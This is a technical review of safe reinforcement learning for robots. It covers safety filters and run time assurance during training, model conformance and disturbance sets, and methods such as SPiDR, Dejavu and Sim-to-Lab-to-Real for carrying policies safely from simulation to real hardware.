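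Without the safeguard, every policy broke the limits, although larger penalties reduced the number of violations. The violations can't be detected from the return, because a policy earns more by flying the full figure-eight than by staying inside the permitted region. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against removing the safeguard, even after training with a correction penalty.

### The run time assurance experiments

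Aerospace engineers call such a safeguard *run time assurance*. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 policies, partly to find out whether policies come to depend on the safeguard. They used ten random seeds for each setting and tested every trained policy 100 times with the safeguard and 100 times without it.

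One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the others, a simulated spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and had to come within 20 metres of it at less than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit fell as it approached. The table shows the success rates of PPO policies trained with a safeguard that switches to a backup controller when necessary.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Safeguard on | Safeguard off |
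|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues found that policies trained with a safeguard sometimes come to depend on it. Even within one setting, some random seeds produced dependent policies and others did not, so a single successful policy is little evidence about the method that produced it. Dependence was more common with PPO than with SAC, but this comparison is weak because SAC rarely learned to dock.

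A policy can also come to depend on the safeguard if training records the executed actions instead of the ones the policy chose. When PPO learned this way, it kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the safeguard but for only 65 on average without it. Krasowski and colleagues found the same weakness when they left the safeguard on.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a newer ablation, which trains policies without the safeguard and its penalty instead of removing the safeguard after training. The policies choose both what to do and how long to wait before the next control update, and longer waits reduce communication. Training without the safeguard and penalty shortened the waits by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8 on three simulated systems. The paper describes the safeguard as a floor that the policy can make use of. On this view, some dependence is an advantage, because a policy can wait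 longer if the safeguard will step in. The experiment does not show how a policy trained with the safeguard would perform after losing it.

### Why the results differ

The size of the penalty explains much of the disagreement. In the docking tasks, each step with an intervention deducted 0.001 points, while a successful docking earned 1 point. In the two-dimensional task, one group of policies trained with this penalty and a safeguard that makes the smallest possible correction needed about 199 corrections per run. The penalties totaled only 0.2 points per run, so they did little to discourage actions that needed correcting. When the safeguard was removed, these policies broke the speed limit in about 153 steps per run.

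Hamilton and colleagues also trained policies without a safeguard but with a penalty of at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit, a hundred times as much. PPO policies trained this way averaged only about one violation per run. The heavy safety reward in *CBF-RL* and the drone's results at α = 10 fit the same pattern, but Hamilton and colleagues did not vary the size of the penalty.

Whether the safeguard can be removed also depends on the task. A pendulum earns the most reward in its safest position, upright, so a good policy rarely needs correcting. The drone's reward encourages it to cross the limit, and a spacecraft rewarded for getting closer collects that reward sooner if it approaches faster. In such tasks, a policy can earn more reward by proposing excessive actions and relying on the safeguard to reduce them.

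The type of correction can even make dependence unavoidable, as with the ray mask, which shifts safe actions too.

Finally, studies count different things as safe. In the two-dimensional docking task, one group of policies trained without a penalty docked in 85 per cent of runs with the safeguard and 83 per cent without it. Judged by docking rate, these policies did not depend on the safeguard, but without it they broke the speed limit in 155 of about 230 steps per run. The success rates in *CBF-RL* count runs that reach the goal without a collision, even if they break the barrier condition.

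Even the policies that Hamilton and colleagues regard as independent of the safeguard violated limits without it. In three-dimensional docking, the penalised policies broke a limit about 1.2 times per run with the safeguard off. With it on, the same policies triggered it only once in 1,000 runs, so the two counts may use slightly different limits.

### What removal gives up

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) states that an unfiltered policy does not inherit the filter's guarantee, which is the main loss when the filter is removed. The remaining evidence of safety comes from tests. If a policy completes 1,000 random runs without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. This bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

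Conditions on a real robot can be quite different. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) tested a policy whose training runs could end early whenever it broke a limit. On a real Unitree H1 humanoid, the policy broke limits 10.04 times per second, and adding a filter reduced this to 0.80. The policy had never trained with a filter, so the experiment did not test removal, but the result is a reason not to rely on learned safety alone. Some violations remained even with the filter, so using one on real hardware does not automatically guarantee that the limits will hold.

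Removing the filter also makes the robot harder to adapt. If someone puts a new obstacle in the room, an engineer can add it to a filter immediately, but a policy that has learned a fixed set of constraints generally needs retraining. Mohnot and colleagues therefore keep the filter on and adapt the policy to it. They continue training a finished humanoid controller through the filter, with penalties based on those in *CBF-RL*. The policy also receives data the filter has already calculated about the nearest constraint, including which changes to the action would make it safer.

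They tested this on a real G1 that had to reach past a basketball. The virtual obstacle covered the ball and a margin of about 4 centimetres around it. They compared adapted controllers with unadapted ones, which had continued training without the filter, and kept the filter on in every trial. One adapted controller spent 8 per cent of the time inside the virtual obstacle, compared with 47 per cent for the unadapted version. Operators had to stop the unadapted controller in five of ten trials because the robot thrashed, but never had to stop the adapted one.

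The benefit was smaller with a second controller. Time inside the obstacle fell from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent, while average tracking error rose from 5.5 to 12.2 centimetres. This filter can relax a constraint when it finds no other solution, so Mohnot and colleagues do not claim an unconditional guarantee.

Teaching a policy to propose safe actions is useful even if the safeguard stays in place, because the safeguard's software or sensors may fail. On the simulated drone, raising the correction weight from 1 to 10 reduced return by only 3.4 points with the safeguard on. It also prevented average return from collapsing when the safeguard was off, though the drone could still leave the permitted region.

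## When the proof still holds on the real robot

A safeguard's proof applies to a mathematical model of the robot. It holds on the real robot only if that model is conformant, meaning that it covers everything the real robot does. Training does not improve the model, so a policy can complete millions of simulated steps without a violation and still have no safety guarantee on the real robot. The simulator used for learning can be quite inaccurate without invalidating the proof.

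### Simulator, robot and safeguard model

The safeguard's model predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one:

M(s, a) = {f(s, a) + w : w in W}

As before, f is the model's best prediction and W is the set of disturbances that the engineer allows for. The proof applies as long as every next state lies in M(s, a). So sim(s, a) must lie in M(s, a) during training, and real(s, a) must lie in it on the robot. Both conditions can hold even if the simulator and the robot behave differently.

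Suppose the model predicts that a drone will fly at 1.00 ± 0.05 m/s after the next step. The simulator produces 0.97 m/s and the real drone flies at 1.04 m/s. The simulator is off by 0.07 m/s, more than the model's margin of error, but both speeds are within the predicted range, so the proof covers both. If a tailwind that the model doesn't account for pushes the real drone to 1.08 m/s, the proof no longer covers it, even though the simulated drone has always stayed within the predicted range.

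Training in a crude simulator therefore lowers performance, but the safety guarantee still holds on the robot. Guerrier and colleagues conclude from the sim-to-real gap that robots need safety measures in both training and deployment. However, only the deployed safeguard needs a model that fits the robot.

### What a conformant model has to cover

A *conformance relation* is a formal link between a model and the system it describes. *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) surveys and compares several. The most useful one for collision avoidance is *reachset conformance*, which Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues introduced in *Reachset conformance testing of hybrid automata* (2016). It requires that, for every starting state and input sequence, the model's reachable set at each time step contains every output the real system could produce.

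According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for safety properties to carry over from the model to the real system. It is sufficient because an obstacle outside the predicted set is also outside everything the robot can reach. It is necessary because, if the robot could reach a point outside the predicted set, an obstacle could be there, and a movement that is safe in the model could cause a collision.

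Reachset conformance is the weakest of the three relations that *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) reviews. A stronger one, trace conformance, requires that the model can reproduce each recorded run as a whole. Suppose a model allows a robot to drift up to one centimetre to either side of its path, but only by a constant amount. A real robot that weaves from side to side within that centimetre satisfies reachset conformance but violates trace conformance. The model can be used to prove that the robot won't touch a wall two centimetres away, but not that it moves smoothly.

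The model can be much simpler than the robot. Krasowski and colleagues accept any abstraction that covers both the randomness of the real system and the model's errors. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that model errors often dominate in a heavily simplified model, so the disturbance set mostly compensates for what the equations leave out. The surroundings need a conformant model too. Engineers often model other cars, whose drivers' intentions are unknown, as moving points that can accelerate harder than any real car.

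A more accurate model allows a smaller disturbance set but never an empty one. Liu and Althoff point out in *Reachset Conformance of Forward Dynamic Models for the Formal Analysis of Robots* (2018) that even accurate models do not exactly replicate real systems.

### Fitting the disturbance set to recorded runs

The disturbance set has to come from measurements of the real robot. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, describe a procedure and apply it to a six-joint arm. They used it to design conventional controllers, but an engineer can build a safeguard in the same way:

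1. Choose the equations of the model and decide where disturbances and measurement errors enter them.
2. Let the robot carry out varied movements, and record its inputs and measured outputs.
3. Subtract the model's undisturbed prediction from each measurement. The disturbances and measurement errors have to account for the remainder.
4. Find the smallest disturbance and error sets for which every measurement lies inside the predicted set at its time step.
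5. Rebuild the controller or safeguard with these sets and run the robot again. If a new measurement falls outside the predicted set, add the new data to the recording and repeat the fit.

Suppose a cart receives a command to accelerate at 1 m/s² for 0.1 seconds, so it should gain 0.1 m/s. In three runs it gains 0.08, 0.11 and 0.13 m/s. If the sensors are exact, disturbances of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 m/s² explain the differences, and the smallest interval that contains them runs from −0.2 to 0.3. If the cart gains 0.14 m/s in a later run, the upper end rises to 0.4 and the safeguard has to keep a larger safety margin.

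In general, the fit solves an optimisation problem:

minimise the total size of the predicted sets, subject to y_m(k) ∈ R_m(k) for every test case m and time step k

Here y_m(k) is the measured output and R_m(k) is the predicted set. Liu and colleagues measure a set's size by adding the side lengths of the smallest box around it. Without this term, a very large disturbance set would satisfy every condition, and the resulting safeguard would forbid almost every action.

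For a linear model whose zonotopes have fixed directions, only the centres and generator lengths are unknown, and a linear program can find them. An ordinary computer solved it within seconds, even for a large recording. The arm moved for 33 minutes and 20 seconds, with a measurement every 4 milliseconds. Liu and colleagues treated each measurement as the start of a new test case, which gave 497,880 per joint.

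They fitted several models to this recording. The simplest described only the arm's mechanics. Others added the observer, which estimates speed from measured positions, or the delay of one time step in each direction between the central computer and the motors. The table gives the results for the first joint.

| Model | Total size of predicted sets | Acceleration disturbance (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|
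| Mechanics only | 0.0322 | 2.20 |
| With observer | 0.0032 | 1.73 |
| With delay | 0.0025 | 1.78 |
| With observer and delay | 0.0022 | 0.76 |

All four models fit every measurement, but the most detailed one needs only a third of the acceleration disturbance that the simplest one needs. Much of what looked like random disturbance was predictable behaviour that the simple equations had left out. Liu and colleagues show that errors in the estimated starting state also end up in the fitted sets, so better sensing makes the sets smaller.

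Later work extends the procedure beyond linear models. *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems* covers systems that switch between modes. It adapts a model until it conforms to measurements of a real autonomous vehicle. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* lists methods for nonlinear systems and for adding new data as it arrives. It also cites a recent result that conformant models of a system's parts combine into a conformant model of the whole, which makes large systems easier to handle.

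### What finite data cannot exclude

The experiments on the arm also showed that a model can fit half a million test cases and still fail. Liu and colleagues used the fitted models to design new controllers that minimize the tracking error. The controllers designed from models without the delay corrected errors far too aggressively and made the real arm unstable. The new measurements then required disturbance sets so large that the next round of the design had no solution.

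Liu and colleagues give two reasons: reachset conformance does not guarantee that a robot is stable when its model is, and the recorded movements had not excited the relevant behaviour. Deliberately recording unstable behaviour could endanger the arm and its operators, so they recommend running several candidate models through the loop and discarding those that fail.

The loop worked for the models that included the delay. For the model with the delay but no observer, the first fit gave an acceleration disturbance of 4.71 rad/s² for the last joint. A run with the new controller then produced measurements outside the predicted set, and the second fit raised the disturbance to 6.59 rad/s² and made the controller gentler. The model with both observer and delay needed no second round.

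A learned policy can cause the same problem as a new controller. If the engineer records the robot under a cautious hand-written controller and then installs a policy that turns sharply at full speed, the robot enters conditions missing from the recording. The engineer should also record runs with the trained policy and check them against the model.

Even then, the data cannot prove conformance. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* notes that with a finite number of samples, conformance can only be checked for those samples. The next run may bring a stronger gust, a weaker battery or a heavier load. According to *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), more test cases make unseen runs more likely to fit, and statistical theory can quantify this probability. But two of the arm's test cases that start 4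 milliseconds apart share most of their measurements, so 33 minutes of movement provide much less evidence than 497,880 independent runs would.

A hard guarantee on a real robot therefore depends on the disturbances staying inside the fitted set, an assumption that only experience with the robot can support.

### The drone's error bound

The drone experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues show how large measured errors affect a guarantee. Their safeguard uses a single number as its disturbance bound, the largest allowed distance between the predicted and actual next state. In simulation, they started the drone in random permitted states, applied random actions and found a maximum error of 0.0205. For the real flights, the maximum was 0.1267.

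The second figure is six times the first, but not all of the increase comes from the difference between simulation and reality. In simulation, the safeguard used the drone's full equations with twelve state variables and predicted 20 milliseconds ahead, while on the real drone it used a linear approximation with six and predicted 40 milliseconds ahead. The error also combines metres, metres per second and radians in one number, so it is not a distance.

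Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured errors as large as 0.1267, so a conformant model would have needed a bound at least that large. Because the data contained many outliers, they instead set the bound at the mean error plus three standard deviations, or 0.0515. The model was therefore not conformant even with the data used to set the bound.

It is hard to tell how often the real drone exceeded the bound. If the errors followed a bell curve, they would be more than three standard deviations above the mean on about one step in 740, or roughly once every two flights of 375 steps. But a bell curve produces few outliers, and without any assumption about the distribution, the share of such steps could be as high as 10 per cent, or 37 per flight.

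One such step need not cause a violation, since the error may push the drone away from the limit, or the drone may be far from it. But the safeguard's proof works by induction, so each step relies on the previous one having ended inside the predicted set. If an error takes the drone outside that set, it may be in a state from which no safe plan exists.

Softened constraints, the limits that this safeguard may exceed at a penalty, deal with this situation. For a position x with limit L, they take the form

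x ≤ L + σ, with a penalty of c₁σ + c₂σ² for σ ≥ 0

Here σ is a *slack variable*, and the safeguard incurs that penalty when it raises σ. If the weights c₁ and c₂ are large enough, it raises σ only when no action is valid without slack. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that this allowed the real flights to succeed. Without slack, the safeguard would at some point have found no valid action and needed a separate fallback. But with slack, it may choose an action that it predicts will break a limit.

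The safeguard on the real drone was therefore a well-designed precaution without a hard guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report zero violations in the simulated test flights but give no count for the real ones. Their training figures suggest how much the weaker assumptions matter. In the more realistic simulator used to prepare for the real flights, policies broke a limit in 6.3 per cent of training steps with the safeguard at α = 1, and in 47.7 per cent with plain training. In the simulation study, the rate with the safeguard was only 0.22 per cent.

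Domain randomisation may explain part of this increase, because some simulated variants can lie outside the safeguard's model. To train without violations, an engineer has to widen the disturbance set to cover every simulated variant, even those that no real drone would match.

### How worse physics makes the safeguard stricter

Dynamics mismatch between training and deployment increases safeguard mismatch. The less accurately the model describes the robot, the larger the disturbance set has to be, and the fewer actions the safeguard can verify. For the braking robot, a disturbance of 0.5 m/s² was enough to require braking where the robot could otherwise have accelerated. The safeguard therefore intervenes more often when a policy trained without one is deployed.

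Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggested this link as a possible reason for the larger gain on the real drone. The explanation is plausible but untested, because they never varied the error bound alone. Too much else differed between the two studies. The simulated policy controlled four rotors 50 times a second, while the real one commanded roll and pitch 25 times a second. The real drone could tilt by at most 0.25 radians, half the limit in the simulation study, and a tighter limit can cause more interventions even with a perfect model. The policies also came from different simulators. A proper test would compare training with and without the safeguard on one task at several error bounds.

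Such a test might not show a steady trend. In the room with the partition, a small disturbance bound might leave the gap open, so both kinds of training lead to the same route. A larger bound closes the gap, and the drone trained without the safeguard hovers in front of it while the drone trained with the safeguard takes the detour. If the bound is so large that the safeguard also blocks the detour, both drones hover and the benefit of training with the safeguard disappears.

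The link also affects the order of work, because a policy can perform worse when a stricter safeguard replaces the one it trained with. The real drone's policies had this problem to some degree, because their safeguard used a model identified from simulated data during training but one identified from real flights during deployment. Engineers can avoid the problem by recording data from the real robot before training and then training with the safeguard built from that data, even if it is stricter than the simulator requires.

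### Provably safe learning on hardware

Few tests on physical robots combine reinforcement learning with a verified safeguard. Krasowski writes that most provably safe approaches, including those in the dissertation, are "mainly evaluated in simulation". Two of the dissertation's methods ran on hardware, one on a model racing car and one on a small mobile robot.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022), Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues describe a car that is 51 centimetres long, drives at up to 0.5 m/s and detects obstacles with a laser scanner. They fitted a disturbance set and a set of measurement errors to recordings of the real car. The disturbances were small. The acceleration deviated from the model by at most 0.007 m/s² and the turning rate by at most 0.0132 radians per second. Over the two seconds that the safeguard looks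 ahead, the deviation in turning rate adds up to at most about 1.5 degrees.

The safeguard computes everywhere the car could be during those two seconds for all permitted actions at once, taking into account the car's length and width, and keeps track of which action leads where. It rules out the actions that could make the car overlap an obstacle, then picks the remaining action closest to the one the policy proposed. The car crashed into an obstacle without the safeguard, but drove around it and reached its goal when the safeguard was on. Kochdumper and colleagues give no success rate over repeated drives.

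The proof behind this drive has two gaps. The first is that it covers only the two seconds of the plan, and the safeguard may not find another safe plan afterwards. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest requiring every plan to end in a safe stop or adding a failsafe planner. The second is that the methods assume instant computation, as Krasowski acknowledges. The correction took 0.14 seconds on average, and the car can travel 7 centimetres in that time. The remedy is to reserve a fixed time for the computation, predict where the car could be when that time is up, and plan from there.

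Kochdumper and colleagues trained the car's policy without the safeguard, on four simulated maps that resembled the real course. They added the safeguard only at deployment, and it succeeded because small corrections were enough to get the car past the obstacle. The same approach worked for their simulated car in 2,000 traffic scenarios, where adding the safeguard reduced collisions from 10 to none and raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 95.35 to 96.25 per cent.

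The experiment on training with the safeguard used only a simulated quadrotor, whose target path led partly through a forbidden region. The policy trained this way flew more smoothly than one that received the safeguard after training. It learned in 400,000 steps, as fast as plain training, whereas a policy trained with a violation penalty needed 2 million and still broke the limits. The disturbance set was assumed rather than taken from a real drone.

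The mobile robot's guarantee is probabilistic. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2022) required the robot to turn aside in a prescribed direction whenever it was about to come within 0.4 metres of a moving obstacle. They added random changes to a hand-designed controller's commands and checked in many sampled runs that the robot still obeyed the rule. They then used reinforcement learning to choose changes from the same range so that the robot reached its goal faster, and checked the finished policy in a second round of sampled runs.

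This method needs no explicit model of the robot, so there is no disturbance set to fit. Conformance still matters, though, because the guarantee applies only to the system that produced the sampled runs. If that was a simulator, the guarantee holds on the real robot only if the robot behaves with the same probabilities. The robot did carry out the manoeuvre on the Robotarium, a laboratory platform for small wheeled robots. This shows that the policy can transfer, but not that the guaranteed probability holds on hardware.

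The racing car's safeguard was fitted to real data, but its policy was trained without the safeguard. Policies for the real Crazyflie were trained with one, but the robot's own data exceeded the error bound. The arm that Thumm and colleagues trained to work beside a person comes closer to combining safeguarded training with a safeguard suited to the real robot, since it had a safeguard in both simulation and operation, but they published no measurements from the real arm. Krasowski calls for tests on robots with more state variables and faster control, where it is still unclear whether the verification can run fast enough.

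## Methods for safe transfer and for learning on the real robot

A safeguard with a hard guarantee needs a conformant model, and for many robots nobody has built one. Other methods require less knowledge of the robot but give a weaker guarantee, usually a limit on the average harm or the probability of harm. Some make the policy cautious where the simulator may be wrong, some test the policy before deployment, and some protect the robot while it learns in the real world.

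All of these methods treat safety separately from task success, because a policy can still succeed at its task after the move to a real robot but no longer be safe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, gives the example of a robot that still places objects accurately but exceeds its force limits. Another robot may still complete its task even though its safety mechanism now intervenes too late.

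### Caution where simulators disagree

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) is meant to make a policy safe the first time it runs on the real robot, without using any data from that robot. The engineer supplies a simulator with adjustable physics, a range for each physics setting, a reward, and a cost, such as 1 for every step in which the robot breaks a limit. On the real robot, the expected sum of discounted costs must stay within a budget.

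Domain randomisation can keep the average cost across the simulators within that budget. But the real robot may resemble one of the worse simulators, or none of them. As and colleagues therefore bound the real cost from above:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL/(1 − γ) × average mismatch

The mismatch is the distance between the probability distributions of the simulated and real next states, averaged over the situations the policy encounters in simulation. L measures how much a small shift in the robot's state can add to later costs. Suppose γ is 0.99, L is 1 per metre and the budget is 25. An average mismatch of 5 centimetres per step adds 4.95 to the bound on the real cost, so a policy with a simulated cost of 18 is certain to meet the budget. At 10 centimetres, the bound for the same policy is 27.9, so it may or may not be safe.

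The mismatch depends on the policy, because simulators are better at some movements than at others. A policy can lower its bound by avoiding movements that the simulator gets wrong. Nobody can calculate the mismatch without the real robot, however, so SPiDR uses disagreement between simulators as a substitute. At each training step, it computes the next state in several randomised simulators, starting from the same state and action. It then adds up the variances of the predicted state variables and charges the result as an extra cost:

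training cost = c + λ × disagreement

For example, three simulators with different tyre friction predict that a model car will leave a straight at 1.99, 2.00 and 2.01 m/s, and a sharp turn at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 m/s. The variances of these speeds are 0.0001 for the straight and 0.04 for the turn. With λ = 10, the straight uses 0.001 of the policy's budget and the turn uses 0.4, so a policy that keeps turning sharply can use up its budget without hitting anything. An ordinary algorithm for constrained problems then finds the best policy within the budget.

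As and colleagues prove that this policy is safe on the real robot if the extra cost is always at least as large as the mismatch term it replaces and some policy can meet the budget with the extra cost included. The first condition is the weak point because the right λ depends on an error that only real data can reveal. If all the simulators leave out the same effect, such as a tailwind, their predictions agree and the extra cost is zero, however wrong they are. A disturbance set fitted to recordings also relies on an assumption about future behaviour, but the engineer has some measurements to support it.

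The robot trials by As and colleagues are still encouraging. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on a remote-controlled race car (five trials per policy) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 (ten). SPiDR met the cost limit on both machines. Plain domain randomisation met it in simulation but clearly broke it on the real robots. On the car it also earned less reward, because it drove too fast and overshot the target. On the Go1, both methods lost about the same amount of reward when moved to the real robot. An older robust method, used with its default settings, followed its commands in only 12 per cent of Go1 trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling.

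In six further tasks, the training and test environments were both simulated but had different physics. SPiDR stayed within the cost limit in all six. In one of them, a racing task whose training simulator left out some effects present in the test, it was the only method to do so. The extra cost can therefore help even when the simulators all omit the same effects, perhaps because their predictions differ on fast manoeuvres, which are also the ones that the missing effects disturb most. In the three tasks where As and colleagues varied the number of simulators per step, eight were enough for safety, and using up to 32 barely lengthened training.

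Like SPiDR, *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* aims for safe transfer between different dynamics. According to the paper, earlier methods guaranteed a safe transfer only if the safety-related dynamics stayed the same. The paper's method removes this restriction by making the policy robust before the transfer.

### Testing a policy on another policy's data

Many robots already have a controller that works safely but not very well. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) show how to replace such a *baseline policy* with better ones trained in simulation. Their method, Dejavu, tests each candidate before it controls the real robot. The test uses only recordings of the baseline policy, so collecting the data adds no risk.

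*Importance sampling* makes this possible by weighting each recorded run according to how likely the candidate would have been to produce it, relative to the baseline. Suppose a delivery robot can take a corner slowly or fast. The baseline takes it fast in 20 per cent of runs, and the candidate would do so in 40 per cent. In 1,000 recorded runs of the baseline, the robot scraped the wall in 8 of 800 slow turns and in 10 of 200 fast ones. The candidate would turn fast twice as often, so each fast run counts double, and each slow run counts 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The expected number of scrapes for the candidate in 1,000 runs is therefore 8 × 0.75 + 10 × 2 = 26.

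The calculation needs no model of the robot, because the recorded outcomes reflect the real physics. It does need a baseline that varies its actions at random, because a candidate's fast turns, for example, can't be assessed if the baseline never turns fast.

The weights multiply across the many decisions in a run. If the candidate is 10 per cent more likely than the baseline to choose each of 100 recorded actions, that run counts almost 14,000 times, and a few such runs would outweigh all the others. Dejavu therefore caps the weights, and its example training method penalises candidates for straying far from the baseline, so the policy improves in small steps. Wherever the cap takes effect, the estimated cost is too low, so the proof assumes that the cap never takes effect. An engineer can check this assumption by averaging the capped weights, which should equal 1 and falls below 1 when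 the cap removes something.

### The betting test

An estimate of 26 scrapes could be too low by luck, so the engineer needs an upper limit on the true average. Dejavu obtains it from a series of imaginary bets against the claim that the candidate is unsafe. The starting capital is 1. Let Y be the weighted cost of a recorded run, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let m be the permitted average on the same scale. After each run, the capital changes to

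new capital = old capital × (1 + b(m − Y))

where b is the size of the bet, chosen before looking at the run. Cheap runs increase the capital and costly runs reduce it. If the candidate's true average is m or higher, the bets at best break even on average. The probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by a result known as Ville's inequality. A capital of 20 therefore justifies releasing the candidate with a 5 per cent risk of error.

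With m = 0.2 and b = 0.5, each zero-cost run multiplies the capital by 1.1, and 32 such runs in a row are enough. One run with the maximum cost multiplies the capital by 0.6 and raises the total number of runs needed to 38. With m = 0.02 and the same b, it takes 302 zero-cost runs. Small values of m are a concern because a higher cap on the weights stretches the scale, which makes m smaller.

With betting, the limit holds simultaneously after every run, so the engineer can check the result as often as desired and stop as soon as the candidate passes. With a conventional test, which has a fixed sample size, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first favourable result would lead to accepting too many unsafe candidates.

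A robot that receives new policies for years goes through many tests, and the small risks of each test add up. Dejavu divides a total risk α among the successive baselines in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which never add up to more than α. When a candidate passes, the share its test used carries over to the next baseline. In a long series of successes, the risk level available to each test therefore approaches about 0.65α instead of shrinking to zero. When a candidate fails, the next one can use the same recordings.

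With that reuse, the guarantee holds only if nobody uses the current baseline's recordings or test results to train or select a candidate. This condition is easy to break in practice, for example when an engineer sees a candidate fail and adjusts the next one in response.

### Why a bad simulator costs only data

The simulator has no part in the test. It only produces candidates, and a poor simulator produces poor ones. Tangri and Calliess express this through the *slack* s, the distance between the candidate's estimated cost and the limit. Apart from constant factors, the expected number of recorded runs needed grows with

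ln(1/α) × the larger of 1 + σ²/s² and Γ/s

Here σ² is the variance of the weighted costs, and Γ is the distance from the limit to the highest possible weighted cost. Halving the slack can almost quadruple the required data when the first term dominates, and doubles it when the second does.

Suppose the real cost limit is 25 and the engineer trains candidates to a stricter limit of 15 in simulation. If the simulator underestimates costs by 6, a candidate that uses its full allowance has a real cost of 21 and a slack of 4. If the simulator underestimates by 8, the slack is 2 and the test needs two to four times as many runs. If it underestimates by 12, the candidate's real cost is 27 and it will most likely never pass. The robot then keeps its old policy, so it stays safe but does not improve.

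Tangri and Calliess tested the method on pairs of simulated environments, one standing in for the real world and the other acting as a deliberately optimistic simulator. The tasks involved a running robot with a speed limit, a robot that had to reach a goal among 16 hazard zones, and a small grid with icy tiles. They allowed a total error risk of 10 per cent and allocated a quarter of it to the possibility that the first policy was already unsafe. They ran each method with 20 random seeds.

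Dejavu met its guarantee in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. Of those, high-confidence policy improvement, an earlier testing method, barely improved its policy, and SPiDR needed its penalty tuned for each environment. Constrained policy optimisation, which learned directly in the "real" environment, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that broke the limit.

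The method needs a lot of data. The two robot tasks had a budget of 10 million steps in the "real" environment, or about 56 hours of operation at 50 steps a second. That is reasonable for a fleet of delivery robots that runs all day, but a lot for a single laboratory arm. The guarantee also assumes that runs are independent, start from the same distribution and follow dynamics that never change. Gear wear would violate the last assumption. The method has not been tested on a physical robot.

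### Learning on the physical robot

Dejavu avoids risky exploration by training only in the simulator. Some robots have to learn in the real world because no simulator captures their surroundings well enough. For these robots, the main reason for a safeguard is to protect people and hardware.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) adds a "lab" stage between simulation and deployment. In simulation, the robot learns a policy that performs the task and a backup policy that keeps away from obstacles. A learned critic estimates how close the robot will come to an obstacle if the backup takes over. In the lab, the task policy continues to learn in more realistic surroundings, and the backup takes over whenever the critic predicts a collision.

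The critic learns from distances instead of from a record of crashes, so it also learns from near misses. In five lab settings, this reduced violations during training by 4 to 77 per cent compared with earlier safe methods. Some violations remained because the critic has to judge distances from camera images and makes mistakes. The robot's success also depended on how early the backup stepped in. In realistic room layouts, the robot reached its goal in 67.8 per cent of test runs with the least cautious of three thresholds, 78.6 per cent with the middle one and 76.2 per cent with the most cautious. In one run with the most cautious setting, the backup steered the robot away from its target and into a tight space near a wall.

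Hsu and colleagues also give a statistical guarantee for rooms the robot has never seen. The robot learns a distribution of policies and draws one at random for use. A theorem from learning theory converts the average result in the training rooms into a lower bound for new ones. The bound gets lower as the lab stage moves the distribution further from its starting point. For the realistic layouts, it guarantees with 99 per cent confidence that at least 79.4 per cent of runs are free of collisions, which still allows a collision in about one run in five. The guarantee for an earlier method with no backup policy was 36.7 per cent.

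The bound applies to new rooms drawn from the same distribution as the lab rooms. The lab in these experiments was a simulation with realistic furniture, so the bound applies to real homes only as far as the simulated rooms represent them. Hsu and colleagues also ran the resulting policies on a four-legged robot in real indoor spaces, and report that it navigated more safely and successfully than with any of the alternatives. They did not test training in the physical world.

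### A recovery shield that learns the dynamics

The backup-based safeguards described earlier simulate a recovery manoeuvre in a known model. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead learns the model while the robot operates. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical method that fits a smooth function to data and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty is small near recorded movements and large in conditions the robot has never experienced.

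Before each action, the shield predicts the robot's states if it takes the action and then follows a backup controller for up to N steps. Each prediction is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with a chosen probability. If every ellipsoid lies in the permitted region and the last one lies in an invariant set around a stable resting point, the robot may carry out the action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over at once. In unfamiliar conditions the ellipsoids are large and seldom pass these checks, so the shield rejects many actions at first and fewer as data comes in.

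The probabilities of failure add up over a run. If the robot may fail to recover with a probability of 0.0001 at each step, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is 90 per cent. This figure assumes that the model's uncertainty estimates are correct and that the errors are roughly normally distributed.

The engineer also has to supply the backup controller and its invariant set. This weakens the claim that the dynamics can be unknown, because proving that a controller keeps the robot inside a set requires a model of the robot, at least near the resting point. For a simulated hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller from the simulator.

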